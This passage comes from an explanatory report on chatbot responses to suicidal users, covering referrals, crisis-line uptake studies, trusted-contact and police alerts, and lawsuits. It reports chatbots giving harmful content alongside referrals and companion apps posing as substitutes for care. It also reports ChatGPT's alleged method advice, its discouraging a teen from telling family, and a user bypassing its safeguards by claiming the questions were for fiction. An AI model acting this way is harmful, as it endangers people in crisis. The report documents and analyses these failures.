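In a hard stop, the assistant gives a crisis line or website and ends the exchange. Saltz and Leibowicz reproduce one reply that apologises, declines to help because the request "contains material related to self-harm" and gives the web address of a suicide prevention association. Google's February 2026 policy for high-risk prompts was also a hard stop. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Google is putting a crisis hotline inside its Gemini AI chatbot* that the card Google introduced in April stays on screen "as the conversation continues",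 so Gemini evidently no longer stops every time.

Defenders of the hard stop fear that a chatbot that keeps talking becomes an unqualified counsellor. Pichowicz argues that the chatbot should plainly say it cannot help and tell the user to seek professional help immediately. Unlike a clinician, a chatbot has no duty of care, and a user comforted by its replies may put off calling someone who has one.

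Common Sense Media's findings lend this view some support. The organization argues that a general assistant can't reliably tell when to give information, when to listen and when to refer someone to outside help. Its *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) rated the overall risk to teenagers as "unacceptable". But it advises teenagers not to use chatbots for emotional support at all, which doesn't settle what a chatbot should do when a teenager using it is already in crisis.

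Critics reply that a hard stop abandons the user. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off someone in crisis may itself be harmful. Golden warns that a person in distress may take an unhelpful response as further proof that their situation is hopeless. A hard stop also comes before the user has tried the number, so they can't return to the conversation if the line is busy or the number is wrong. People who have been cut off once may also learn not to mention suicide again.

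A chatbot may cut off a user in crisis by accident. Hepburn, in *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, told Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, "I'm in crisis, I'm suicidal, I need help right now", and received only a notice that the message limit had been reached. Anthropic has since let Claude end abusive conversations, but TechYes' *Anthropic claude ai chatbot end harmful conversations* reports that the company has instructed Claude not to do so when users show signs that they might hurt themselves.

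The case for continuing depends on what the chatbot goes on to say, and products differ widely in that. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, had a language model play a suicidal person in 960 conversations of 20 turns each with six products: the companion apps Character.AI (as three different characters) and Replika, and the general chatbots Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In half of the conversations the simulated user had suicidal thoughts but no plan, and in the other half they were actively planning suicide. Another model, GPT-5.4, marked each reply for harmful and protective behaviour.

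Coverage of crisis referrals was 5.4% for the companion apps and 82.9% for the general chatbots. The share of conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour was 10.0% for Claude, 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 35.8% for Gemini, but 82.5% for Grok and between 76.7% and 92.5% for the companion apps. When the user moved from thoughts to planning, the companion apps went from acting as a replacement for professional care about twice per conversation to almost six times, which is what defenders of the hard stop fear.

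The gap is too large to dismiss, but the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Six experts approved the definitions that the judging model used, but they did not check how it applied them to the conversations. The judge was also an OpenAI model, so it might favour GPT-5.5. The products may have changed since the tests, which took place between May and July 2026.

Anthropic's tests from December 2025 show that even a relatively careful chatbot makes more mistakes in longer conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk, but in only 86% of longer scenarios. The previous model, Opus 4.1, responded appropriately in 56% of the longer scenarios. A reply that includes a referral can also still be harmful. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) describes research in which models increasingly urged users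 to seek support while also supplying the harmful material those users had asked for.

The companion apps that Liao and colleagues tested would probably have been safer if they had given a correct number and then ended the conversation. For a chatbot that performs well in long conversations, continuing seems better, because the benefit of company while the user tries the line outweighs the risk of a poor reply. This is a judgement rather than a finding. All of these tests used simulated users or scripted messages, so they can't show whether ending the conversation makes real people more or less likely to call.

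### Preparing the user to contact a person

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* proposes a more limited purpose for the rest of the conversation, which is to calm any intention to do harm and make the user readier to take a positive step, usually contacting another person. This conclusion is based on a survey of 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis and interviews with 16 clinicians and advocates.

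They borrow the idea of readiness from the stages of change model in psychology, in which people think about acting, then prepare, then act. Someone who is given only a phone number may still be thinking about whether to act. About a third of the respondents had turned to AI because they feared being judged, and a similar share had nobody available at the time. More than half had never tried a helpline. An assistant can prepare such people by explaining what happens on a call or helping them decide what to say first.

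The survey is weaker evidence for suicidal emergencies than for distress in general. Only four respondents described turning to the chatbot while actively suicidal. The researchers recruited through a mental-health charity's website and newsletter, and 79% of respondents were satisfied with the chatbot's help, so the sample may be missing people whom a chatbot had failed badly.

The example referral below is for an adult in the United States who has told a chatbot, late at night, that they have been thinking about suicide since a fight with their partner.

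> Thank you for telling me. It sounds like tonight has been awful. You can call or text 988 now. It's free, it's open all night and you don't have to give your name. If you don't know how to start, you could send: "I'm having thoughts of suicide and I need to talk to someone." You can keep writing to me while you wait for a reply. If you think you might act on these thoughts, or you're already hurt, call 911. Are you in danger right now?

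| Part of the message | Reason |
|---|---|
| Thanks and sympathy | They answer the fear of judgement, but stay short so that the number comes early. |
| "Call or text 988" | One service, suited to the user's country, with two ways to reach it. The software should take the number from a directory and make it clickable. |
| Free, open all night, no name needed | These details remove common worries. The message doesn't promise complete confidentiality, because a crisis line may involve emergency services if someone is in immediate danger. |
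| A sentence to send | The helpline knows nothing about the chat, and a ready first line saves the user from having to compose one. |
| "You can keep writing to me while you wait" | The user isn't cut off, but the chat is there to support the contact with 988 and not to replace it. |
| "Call 911" | A crisis line can't treat an injury or send help as quickly. |
| "Are you in danger right now?" | If the answer is yes, the next message should deal only with getting emergency help. |

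The example leaves out the usual advice to talk to a loved one. Forty per cent of the survey's respondents had turned to AI after a distressing event in a relationship, and one wrote that her only support was the boyfriend she was having problems with. The assistant could instead ask whether there is anyone else the user would feel comfortable calling.

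## Whether people use the crisis line they are given

Few studies have checked whether people use the crisis line that an app or website gives them. The most direct ones tested a barrier reduction intervention, a short automated exchange in which users say why they would not use a crisis line and receive a reply that addresses their reason. These studies used fixed scripts rather than today's language models, so they show how people respond to an on-screen offer of help, but not whether they would respond the same way to one from ChatGPT.

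### Koko: more people said they had used a service

Jaroszewski and colleagues randomly assigned all 39,450 people who joined Koko during six weeks in 2017 to one of two versions of the service. They studied the 1,580 whose posts Koko flagged as possible crises. All of them saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. The control group then carried on using Koko, while the treatment group was first asked, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?"

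Anyone who answered "very likely" also continued. The others saw a menu of five common worries, and tapping one brought up a few sentences of reassurance. For example, someone who feared that a call would bring the police read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

Only 21.8% of the treatment group said they were very likely to use the services. Five hours later, Koko asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. Of those who replied, 48.9% of the treatment group and 39.8% of the control group said they had, a difference of one extra user for every 11 people treated.

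But only 652 of the 1,580 people replied. If everyone else is counted as a non-user, 20.5% of the treated group used a service, compared with 16.1% of the other group, or one extra user for every 23 people treated. (The paper gives the ratio of these rates as 1.20, but its percentages give 1.27.) Both rates are probably too low, since some of the people who didn't reply must have used a service. The risk of bias also remains, because people who had followed Koko's advice may have been more willing to reply.

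The replies were also vague. For more than two in five of the people who said yes, the researchers didn't know which service they had used, and "tried" could include opening a web page. Morris, one of the three authors, co-founded Koko.

Of the people who had not answered "very likely", 43.3% still reported using a service later, compared with 69.0% of those who had. The "very likely" group never saw the menu of worries, so any benefit from the menu must have been among the others. If the "very likely" group would have used services at the same rate without the exchange, the exchange raised use among the rest from about 32% to 43%.

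### The Dutch helpline: no more people clicked

The Dutch national helpline, 113 Suicide Prevention, offers an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on its website. About 3,800 people complete it each month and 70% of them score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, 2024) reports a test, run in late 2022, of whether a tailored message would help.

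The trial randomised 1,222 people who had severe scores and had not said they were very likely to make contact. Each chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. The treatment group then read a message about that reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help, while the control group read the website's general advice. At the end, both groups could press "exit" or "helpline".

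Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of the treatment group and 35.7% of the control group pressed "helpline", a difference well within chance. The treatment group rated themselves slightly more likely to make contact later (2.78 against 2.55 on a five-point scale), but the helpline is anonymous, so nobody could check whether they did. Stated intentions are weak evidence here, since on Koko almost a third of the people who had said "very likely" reported no use at all.

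### ResourceBot: people opened it and then called nobody

In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) adapted Koko's exchange for use over several days. They recruited 74 American adults with suicidal thoughts in the past week and sent them six surveys a day for two weeks. When someone rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 out of 10, the app sent them ResourceBot, at most once a day.

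The app did this 221 times, to 36 people. They opened and submitted the exchange 87% of the time, though often after skipping part of it. A survey an hour later asked whether they had used a crisis service. Nobody reported using one in any of the 165 responses.

Participants could also open a list of services in the app at any time, and on 199 occasions they selected one to read about. But a separate daily survey recorded only three uses of any crisis resource during the study, and only one was clearly a call to a crisis line. A company that used taps on its crisis banner to measure how often people get help could therefore greatly overestimate it.

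The study had no control group, so it can't show whether ResourceBot changed anything. It was also small enough that, even if the true rate of use were one person in ten, a group of 35 could include no users by chance.

*Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) examines whether people use the crisis lines they see on social media, where platforms often show a hotline automatically to people who search for words such as "suicide". The researchers ran a randomised test of a single-session intervention, a self-contained exercise that people complete in one sitting. They wanted to learn what best supports hope as well as what gets people to call, which seems sensible because many people won't call whatever message they see.

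### Why the results differ

| | Koko | Dutch helpline | ResourceBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1,580 people whose posts suggested a crisis | 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts, none "very likely" to make contact | 74 people with recent suicidal thoughts, 36 of whom received the tool |
| What the control group saw | A list of services | A question about their reasons, then general advice | No control group |
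| How researchers measured use | Users' own reports, typically about 11 hours later | A recorded click | Users' own reports, an hour later |
| Missing results | 59% did not reply | 37% left before the end | 14% of follow-up surveys unanswered |
| Result | 48.9% against 39.8% | 33.1% against 35.7% | No reported use |

The control groups may explain much of the gap between the Koko and Dutch helpline results. On Koko, only the treatment group had to think about whether it would use the services. In the Dutch trial, both groups had to say what was holding them back and then read advice that encouraged contact, so the trial tested only whether tailoring that advice helped. Perhaps asking people about using a service helps, and tailoring the advice to their answers adds nothing.

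Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their opening question could have changed people's behaviour by itself. One of Koko's results fits that explanation, since neither the worry people chose to read about nor the number of worries they explored affected whether they later used a service. A trial could settle this by giving one group only the list, a second the question, and a third the question and the reassurance.

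The outcome measures also differ. Koko's users reported back to the same bot that had urged them to get help, and it had urged the treatment group more. Recording clicks avoids that problem, but it misses people who call the next day and counts people who press the button and then say nothing.

Chance could explain some of the remaining difference between the two trials. The Dutch result is compatible with anything from a fall of about nine percentage points to a rise of about four, and Koko's is compatible with a rise as small as one point, so a true rise of one to four points would fit both.

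Koko's users were also young, with an average age of 18 in a separate survey. In the Dutch trial, older people were less likely to click. ResourceBot's participants were 35 on average. A third of them had called a crisis line before, and they rated its helpfulness at 1.1 out of 5.

In Koko's control group, which got a plain list of services, uptake was roughly 16% to 40%, depending on what happened to the people who never replied. There is little evidence that a scripted exchange raises uptake. An exchange takes very little to add, so a developer has good reason to include one, but it would be unwise to count on many more calls as a result.

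### Why people don't call

Each study used its own list of reasons. The Dutch participants could choose only one reason, and the ResourceBot figures are shares of follow-up surveys, not of people.

| Reason | Koko | Dutch helpline | ResourceBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| I just want to chat | 53% | – | – |
| I don't want the police involved | 43% | – | – |
| My thoughts are too intense, or I'm scared to talk about my feelings | 31% | 19% | – |
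| I don't trust professionals | 20% | – | – |
| I don't have a phone | 14% | – | – |
| My problems aren't serious enough | – | 27% | – |
| It won't help | – | 21% | 46% |
| I can handle it myself | – | 12% | 42% |
| I'm scared people will find out | – | 11% | – |
| It takes too much time or effort | – | – | 20% |
| I felt better without it | – | – | 15% |

The most common reason on Koko is probably the most relevant to chatbots, since their users have also come to chat. Some of these people may accept a crisis service that works by text. When ResourceBot offered a choice, people picked text services 81 times and phone services 19 times. On Koko, more than three times as many people reported using Crisis Text Line as reported using a suicide hotline.

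A few sentences can't do much to change the belief that calling won't help. Some people hold it because of experience, as did the ResourceBot participants who had called before. Coppersmith and colleagues also cite a national survey in which only seven of 23 people with serious distress who had used 988 said they were very likely to use it again. MDedge reports on a survey of 118 young adults in Oregon with suicidal thoughts, in which doubts about effectiveness also came up. Respondents who had never texted a crisis line also mentioned embarrassment.

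The Dutch participants who thought their problems weren't serious enough had all scored in the severe range. Koko had heard similar things from its users while preparing its menu, but left the subject out because it couldn't know which users were wrong about whether they were in danger, and it didn't want to seem dismissive. A chatbot that can hold a conversation could say more than a menu can, for example that people call crisis lines for many kinds of distress and don't have to prove that theirs is bad enough.

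Koko's figure of under 1% is an average over all callers, so reassurance about the police based on it is least accurate for the people in the greatest danger. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) summarises a study of 491 callers whom US lifeline counsellors judged to be at imminent risk. About a quarter of them had emergency services sent to them without their agreement. To be honest, the reassurance would need to mention this exception as well as the average.

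Counsellors can also contact people where they are already writing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)*, used a classifier to find suicidal comments on the Chinese social network Sina Weibo. They sent private messages to 12,486 people, offering hotline numbers and a conversation with a trained counsellor in the same message thread. About 19% wrote back. Of the 1,403 people who gave valid answers to a questionnaire, just over half had never sought help for their suicidal thoughts. The study had no control group, but the project evidently reached many people whom a hotline had not.

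### Whether reaching a line helps

Increasing calls to crisis lines is useful only if the calls help people. Hoffberg and colleagues found 33 studies of crisis lines published between 1990 and 2018 and judged 80% of them to be at high risk of bias. About half measured only what happened during the contact. Two were randomised trials, but neither compared people who reached a line with similar people who didn't. One compared counsellors with and without extra training, and the other compared programmes for worried relatives and friends.

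Callers tend to feel better by the end of the call. In 100 recorded calls to an Australian children's helpline, suicidal thoughts eased significantly, although 14% of callers were still suicidal when they hung up. The quality of the help varies widely. Researchers who listened to 1,431 American calls in 2003 and 2004 found that counsellors didn't ask about suicidal thoughts in half of the calls, and that 15.6% of the calls fell below minimum standards. Training can improve the quality of help. In the counsellor trial, the odds that a caller became less suicidal during the call were 74% higher with a trained counsellor.

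*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24 studies, 16 of them on phone or text-based support. Distress and suicidal thoughts fell consistently after contact, except in a moderated online peer-support forum, where 35% of the people surveyed felt better and 12% felt worse. Most of the evidence covers short-term effects, and the review did not formally grade the studies' quality.

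Many callers don't follow the crisis line's own referrals to longer-term care either. Gould and colleagues interviewed 654 callers to the US lifeline about two weeks after counsellors had referred them to health care. Hoffberg and colleagues report that 41.9% had followed through. Spahn and colleagues give a figure of 44% for the same study, but with a smaller sample of 376 callers.

The share was 76.7% among callers already in treatment, but only 26.1% among the others. If 16% to 40% of the people a chatbot refers use a crisis line, and 26% of those then follow a referral to treatment, only 4% to 10% of the people referred would reach a therapist or doctor. These figures come from different populations, so the result is only an illustration, but it suggests that few people would get into treatment through a crisis line alone.

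People seem more likely to follow up on a referral when the services are more closely linked. When the US Veterans Crisis Line referred callers who had not recently used the veterans' health system, 71% of those in the analysis attended an appointment there within a week. That figure comes from medical records rather than callers' memories. But these callers had a particular health system ready to receive them, and most chatbot users don't have one.

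### Evidence from 988

The strongest recent argument for crisis lines is that fewer young people in the United States died by suicide than expected after the 988 number was introduced in July 2022. A research letter published in the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2026 compared suicides among people aged 15 to 34 with the number projected from earlier trends. AJMC (2026) reports 35,529 deaths, 11% fewer than the 39,901 expected. Suicides were 18.2% below the expected level in the states where answered calls had risen most, compared with 10.6% in the states where they had risen least.

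Becker's Behavioral Health's *988 lifeline tied to 11% drop in youth suicide deaths* describes some checks on the letter's result. Cancer deaths showed no similar fall, and leaving the pandemic years out of the model made no difference. Suicides among people over 65 fell by 4.5%. The study is observational, though, and the states that invested in 988 may have improved other mental health services at the same time.

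The comparison between states also gives reason to doubt that 988 caused the whole shortfall in suicides. Monthly calls rose by 146% in the high-uptake states and by only 23.6% in the low-uptake ones, yet suicides fell well below the expected level in both. If 988 were responsible for all of the shortfall, the low-uptake states should probably have seen a much smaller one. The shortfall was 7.6 percentage points larger in the high-uptake states. That difference is better evidence of an effect than the national total, though it could also have other causes.

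Few people use the 988 crisis line. In a June 2023 survey cited in *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*, under 1% of American adults had used 988 for themselves, compared with 6% of those with serious distress in the previous month.

KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that 988 received 15% more calls, texts and chats in March 2026 than a year earlier. Experts quoted in PBS's *988 hotline linked to thousands of fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* say call centres have too little funding to meet the need. If chatbots sent many more people to 988, some might wait longer for an answer.

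### What nobody counts

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published figures on how many users contact a crisis line after a chatbot refers them. Privacy makes this harder to measure, since OpenAI does not give crisis-line counsellors access to users' chats or accounts. But a company could count presses of its call button without reading what users say afterwards.

Crisis lines could count how many people chatbots refer to them by asking people how they found the service. Official figures on 988, the US crisis line, focus on how busy it is. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports that the government judges the line's capacity mainly by the number of contacts, the share answered and the waiting time. Crisis Text Line has begun to look at chatbots. *Natural Language Processing Analysis of Discussions about Chatbots In Crisis Conversations* (Olson, Madeira and Zuromski,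 2026), a conference poster, examined what people had said about chatbots in more than 12,000 crisis conversations from 2025.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known lawsuit over a chatbot and a suicide concerns someone who received many referrals. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a suicide note. They acknowledge that the chatbot also gave him crisis-line information, but say he could get past its safeguards by claiming his questions were for a story. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone.

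In its November 2025 response, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. The company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around the safeguards. Other families have since sued. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a lawsuit by a mother who alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.

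OpenAI cites the 100 referrals as evidence that ChatGPT did its job, but they are also evidence that the referrals weren't working. There is little reason to expect someone who has passed over the same offer ten times to accept it the eleventh time, and Coppersmith and colleagues warn that people easily get used to fixed messages and ignore them. According to the complaint, the conversations also contained harmful material, and rewording the referrals would not make up for that.

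A single case can't show whether a different offer would have saved him, and people helped by a referral have no reason to go to court. But a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could ask whether the user acted on its last suggestion, as Koko did after five hours. If the user never called, it could ask why and suggest something else, such as a text line or a person they already trust.

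## Alerting a trusted contact, a parent or the authorities

Many people never call the crisis line they are given, so some companies have begun to alert a friend the user has named, a parent or the police, which gives the user less say over who finds out.

### ChatGPT's Trusted Contact

OpenAI describes its version in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). An adult user names one person in the settings, giving an email address and ideally a phone number. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline or don't answer, OpenAI tells the user, who can choose someone else. Either the user or the contact can end the arrangement at any time. The feature works only on personal accounts, so it doesn't cover someone using ChatGPT through an employer's workspace.

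Once the contact has accepted, automated systems check the user's conversations for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern. If they find any, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact first. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short notice by email, text message, WhatsApp or the app.

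On its help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that conversations will go to these reviewers only if the user has received the warning. The warning gives the user a chance to call their trusted contact before OpenAI does, but it also gives a user who doesn't want help a chance to stop writing about suicide or remove the contact.

The notice gives only the general reason for the alert and includes nothing the user wrote. Another help page, *Being someone's trusted contact*, advises the recipient to ask plainly about suicide, because research shows that asking doesn't increase suicidal thoughts. It warns against making the person feel guilty, for example by telling them how much their death would hurt others. If the contact can't reach the user, OpenAI suggests trying another person the user trusts, and calling the emergency services if the danger may be immediate. An alert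 can therefore still lead to a police visit, but only if someone who knows the user decides to call.

Leaving the conversation out of the alert protects the user's privacy, but it also prevents the contact from telling a passing remark from a plan for that night. The review may take an hour, and the contact may be asleep by then. Since each account can have only one contact, OpenAI has nobody else to notify. The company says the feature is not an emergency service.

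### Who would sign up

In September 2026, NPR tested how users would learn about Trusted Contact. Its reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen a message about it. A colleague new to ChatGPT then created an account, and the app didn't mention the feature. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. It acknowledged the feature only after the reporter insisted.

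OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact doesn't yet work in voice mode, which may explain the denial. A spokesperson reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. One new user and a handful of existing ones are too small a sample to estimate how many people have heard of the feature, but their experience shows that OpenAI doesn't offer it to everyone.

The spokesperson also said that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when someone types about suicidal thoughts. A contact chosen at that point may be added too late to help that night, because the contact has to accept first and can take a week to do so. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

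Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone very upset to follow. Her organisation had held focus groups with people who struggle with suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt. The participants wanted to be able to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

These people already attended peer support groups and had told others about their suicidal thoughts. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expects more reluctance from those who have never told anyone. People who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden and others would be better off without them. To someone who thinks this way, naming a contact means burdening a friend further. Lockman doubts that a chatbot can help people overcome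 that belief or replace a trained professional in helping them decide whom to choose. She still sees the feature as another opportunity for human support. Her doubts apply most to people like Sophie Rottenberg, who had told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts.

Enrolment limits how many people these alerts can help. In the earlier example of a million users with 1,500 at risk, suppose that 5% of those at risk have an active contact. OpenAI could then send alerts about at most 75 of them. If the software and reviewers pass on 70% of those cases, and 70% of the contacts get through to the user in time, contacts would reach about 37 people. Perfect detection and review would raise that to about 53, while doubling enrolment would raise it to about 74. These percentages are invented, but in this example OpenAI would probably gain more from asking every new user to name a contact than from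 improving its detector.

### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced a similar alert for teenagers' parents in autumn 2025, as part of its parental controls. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that parents who have linked their account to their teenager's can't read the conversations. In rare cases, when the company's systems and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents by email, text message or push notification. Adam Raine's parents might have received an alert if the feature had existed and they had linked their account to his.

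OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for families with linked accounts, alerts sent or mistaken alerts, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a typical alert is about a suicidal child or one who was writing a sad story.

A teenager may also be in distress because a parent hits them, or because they are gay and afraid of how the family will react. Saltz and Leibowicz list LGBTQ+ people, and transgender youth in particular, among the groups at higher risk of suicide, so this fear of the family's reaction is probably more common among suicidal teenagers than among others. Leaving the conversation out of the notice protects the teenager only partly, because a suspicious parent can demand to see the phone. Teenagers who expect that may move to an account or a chatbot that their parents don't know about.

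Adults avoid this difficulty by choosing their own contact. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said it was exploring whether teenagers could also name a trusted emergency contact, with parental oversight, but its Trusted Contact feature is open only to adults. It would be safer for a teenager's family to agree in advance on a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor. Reviewers could then notify that person when the teenager describes abuse at home.

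### When the company calls the police

A welfare check is a visit, often by police, to find out whether someone is safe. It may be the only way to help a person who has already hurt themselves and isn't answering the phone. But Saltz and Leibowicz report that people with experience of such "active rescue" call it fraught, especially for minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence. Fear of the police keeps some people from using crisis lines, and it could also keep them from confiding in a chatbot.

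In August 2025, OpenAI said that a small team reviews the conversations of users who appear to be planning to harm someone else. The reviewers can ban the user, and if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may go to the police. But OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private.

The announcement drew criticism that OpenAI intervenes too much and that it intervenes too little. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that people were incensed to learn that OpenAI scans conversations and may call the police. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) pointed out that a human therapist would have had to tell someone that a suicidal woman was a danger to herself, but ChatGPT had told nobody.

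There is good reason to distinguish suicide risk from threats to others. A suicidal user can still accept help, and an unwanted police visit burdens the person it is supposed to protect. The target of an attack, however, can't protect herself from a threat she doesn't know about. The two cases can overlap, since some people plan both murder and suicide.

A 25-year-old Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month and then himself. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office in May 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), relays USA Today's account of what followed. An officer who read the messages saw rehearsal and planning in them rather than vague venting. Police checked that the woman was safe. She had saved many threatening messages he had sent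 her directly. The man pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

He had also told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns. His lawyer later said that he owned none, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. Reviewers who can see only a conversation cannot check such a claim. Here the police could compare the chats with the messages the woman had saved. Successful tips are the ones that reach the news, so this case shows that a referral can work but not how often referrals do.

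OpenAI's three kinds of alert differ in how much they reveal and in how much choice the user has:

| Recipient | Who chooses the recipient | Reason for the alert | What the recipient learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted contact | The user, in advance | A serious concern about suicide | That the user discussed suicide |
| Parent | The family, by linking accounts | Possible signs of a teenager's acute distress | Only what OpenAI thinks the parent needs to keep the teenager safe |
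| Police | OpenAI | An imminent and credible risk to others | In the Florida case, two months of the user's messages |

### The Tumbler Ridge attacker's account

Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, murdered eight people with a gun in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026 and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Over several days in June 2025, she had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), and an automated system had flagged her messages. About a dozen employees reviewed the account. Some recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders overruled them, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026).

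O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to the Canadian government that the company had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules then required for a referral. The ban also failed to keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. She used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its rules for referring accounts. Users no longer had to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to treat a risk as imminent. Mental-health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules the company would have referred the June 2025 account. She also promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that OpenAI would also re-examine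 older flagged cases, but the company didn't confirm this to the news site BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. With about 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 referrals is roughly one for every six million people. That is far from mass reporting, but the total doesn't show how many of the 200 cases were dangerous. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which could include that information.

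OpenAI is also letting ChatGPT end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and it may pause the accounts of users who have several such chats (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*, 2026). As with Van Rootselaar's ban, neither measure alerts a third party who could help, and the user may carry on elsewhere.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting. No court has tested that allegation. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the victims' families have also sued, and that OpenAI wants the California court to dismiss dozens of their claims, arguing that the case belongs in British Columbia. The province's attorney general says OpenAI refused to hand over the shooter's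 chats, and the company is contesting a separate order from the provincial privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

Until the chats become public, outsiders can't judge whether the decision in June 2025 was reasonable given what the reviewers knew. It is also unclear what the police would have done with a report eight months before the attack. They might have uncovered a serious danger, or closed the case after speaking to a teenager who denied everything.

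### A duty to warn

Therapists in California have had a duty to protect potential victims since *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the university that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist informed the campus police, who briefly detained the man. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 the state's supreme court ruled that when therapists determine, or by the standards of their profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, they must take reasonable care to protect that person. They could, for example, warn the person or call the police. Many other US states have since adopted some version of the duty.

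Giansante (2026), in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, argues that AI companies should have a legal duty to report, as health professionals do for patients they believe to be seriously dangerous and banks do for transactions linked to money laundering or terrorism. AI companies set their own reporting thresholds and face no penalty for getting them wrong, so they have an incentive to do nothing. The Tumbler Ridge families allege that OpenAI stayed silent because one report would "set a precedent" for reporting every user who planned violence, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

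The comparison with therapists is weaker than it looks, because a therapist knows the patient's name and history, can ask another question, and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week. OpenAI's software searches the conversations of more than a billion people, and its reviewers then see text from strangers, some of whom are writing fiction. Banks are a closer comparison, since they also monitor huge numbers of customers, but an unusual payment reveals much less about someone than their conversations do.

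Mass shootings are also far rarer than suicidal thoughts, so false alarms, which already overwhelm suicide detectors, would be an even greater problem here. If a law punished companies only for failing to report, they would report anyone who might conceivably be dangerous. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, warns that low thresholds could expose users to police investigations or worse. He adds that the same duty would presumably extend to emails, text messages and files stored online, which would encourage companies to monitor nearly everything people write.

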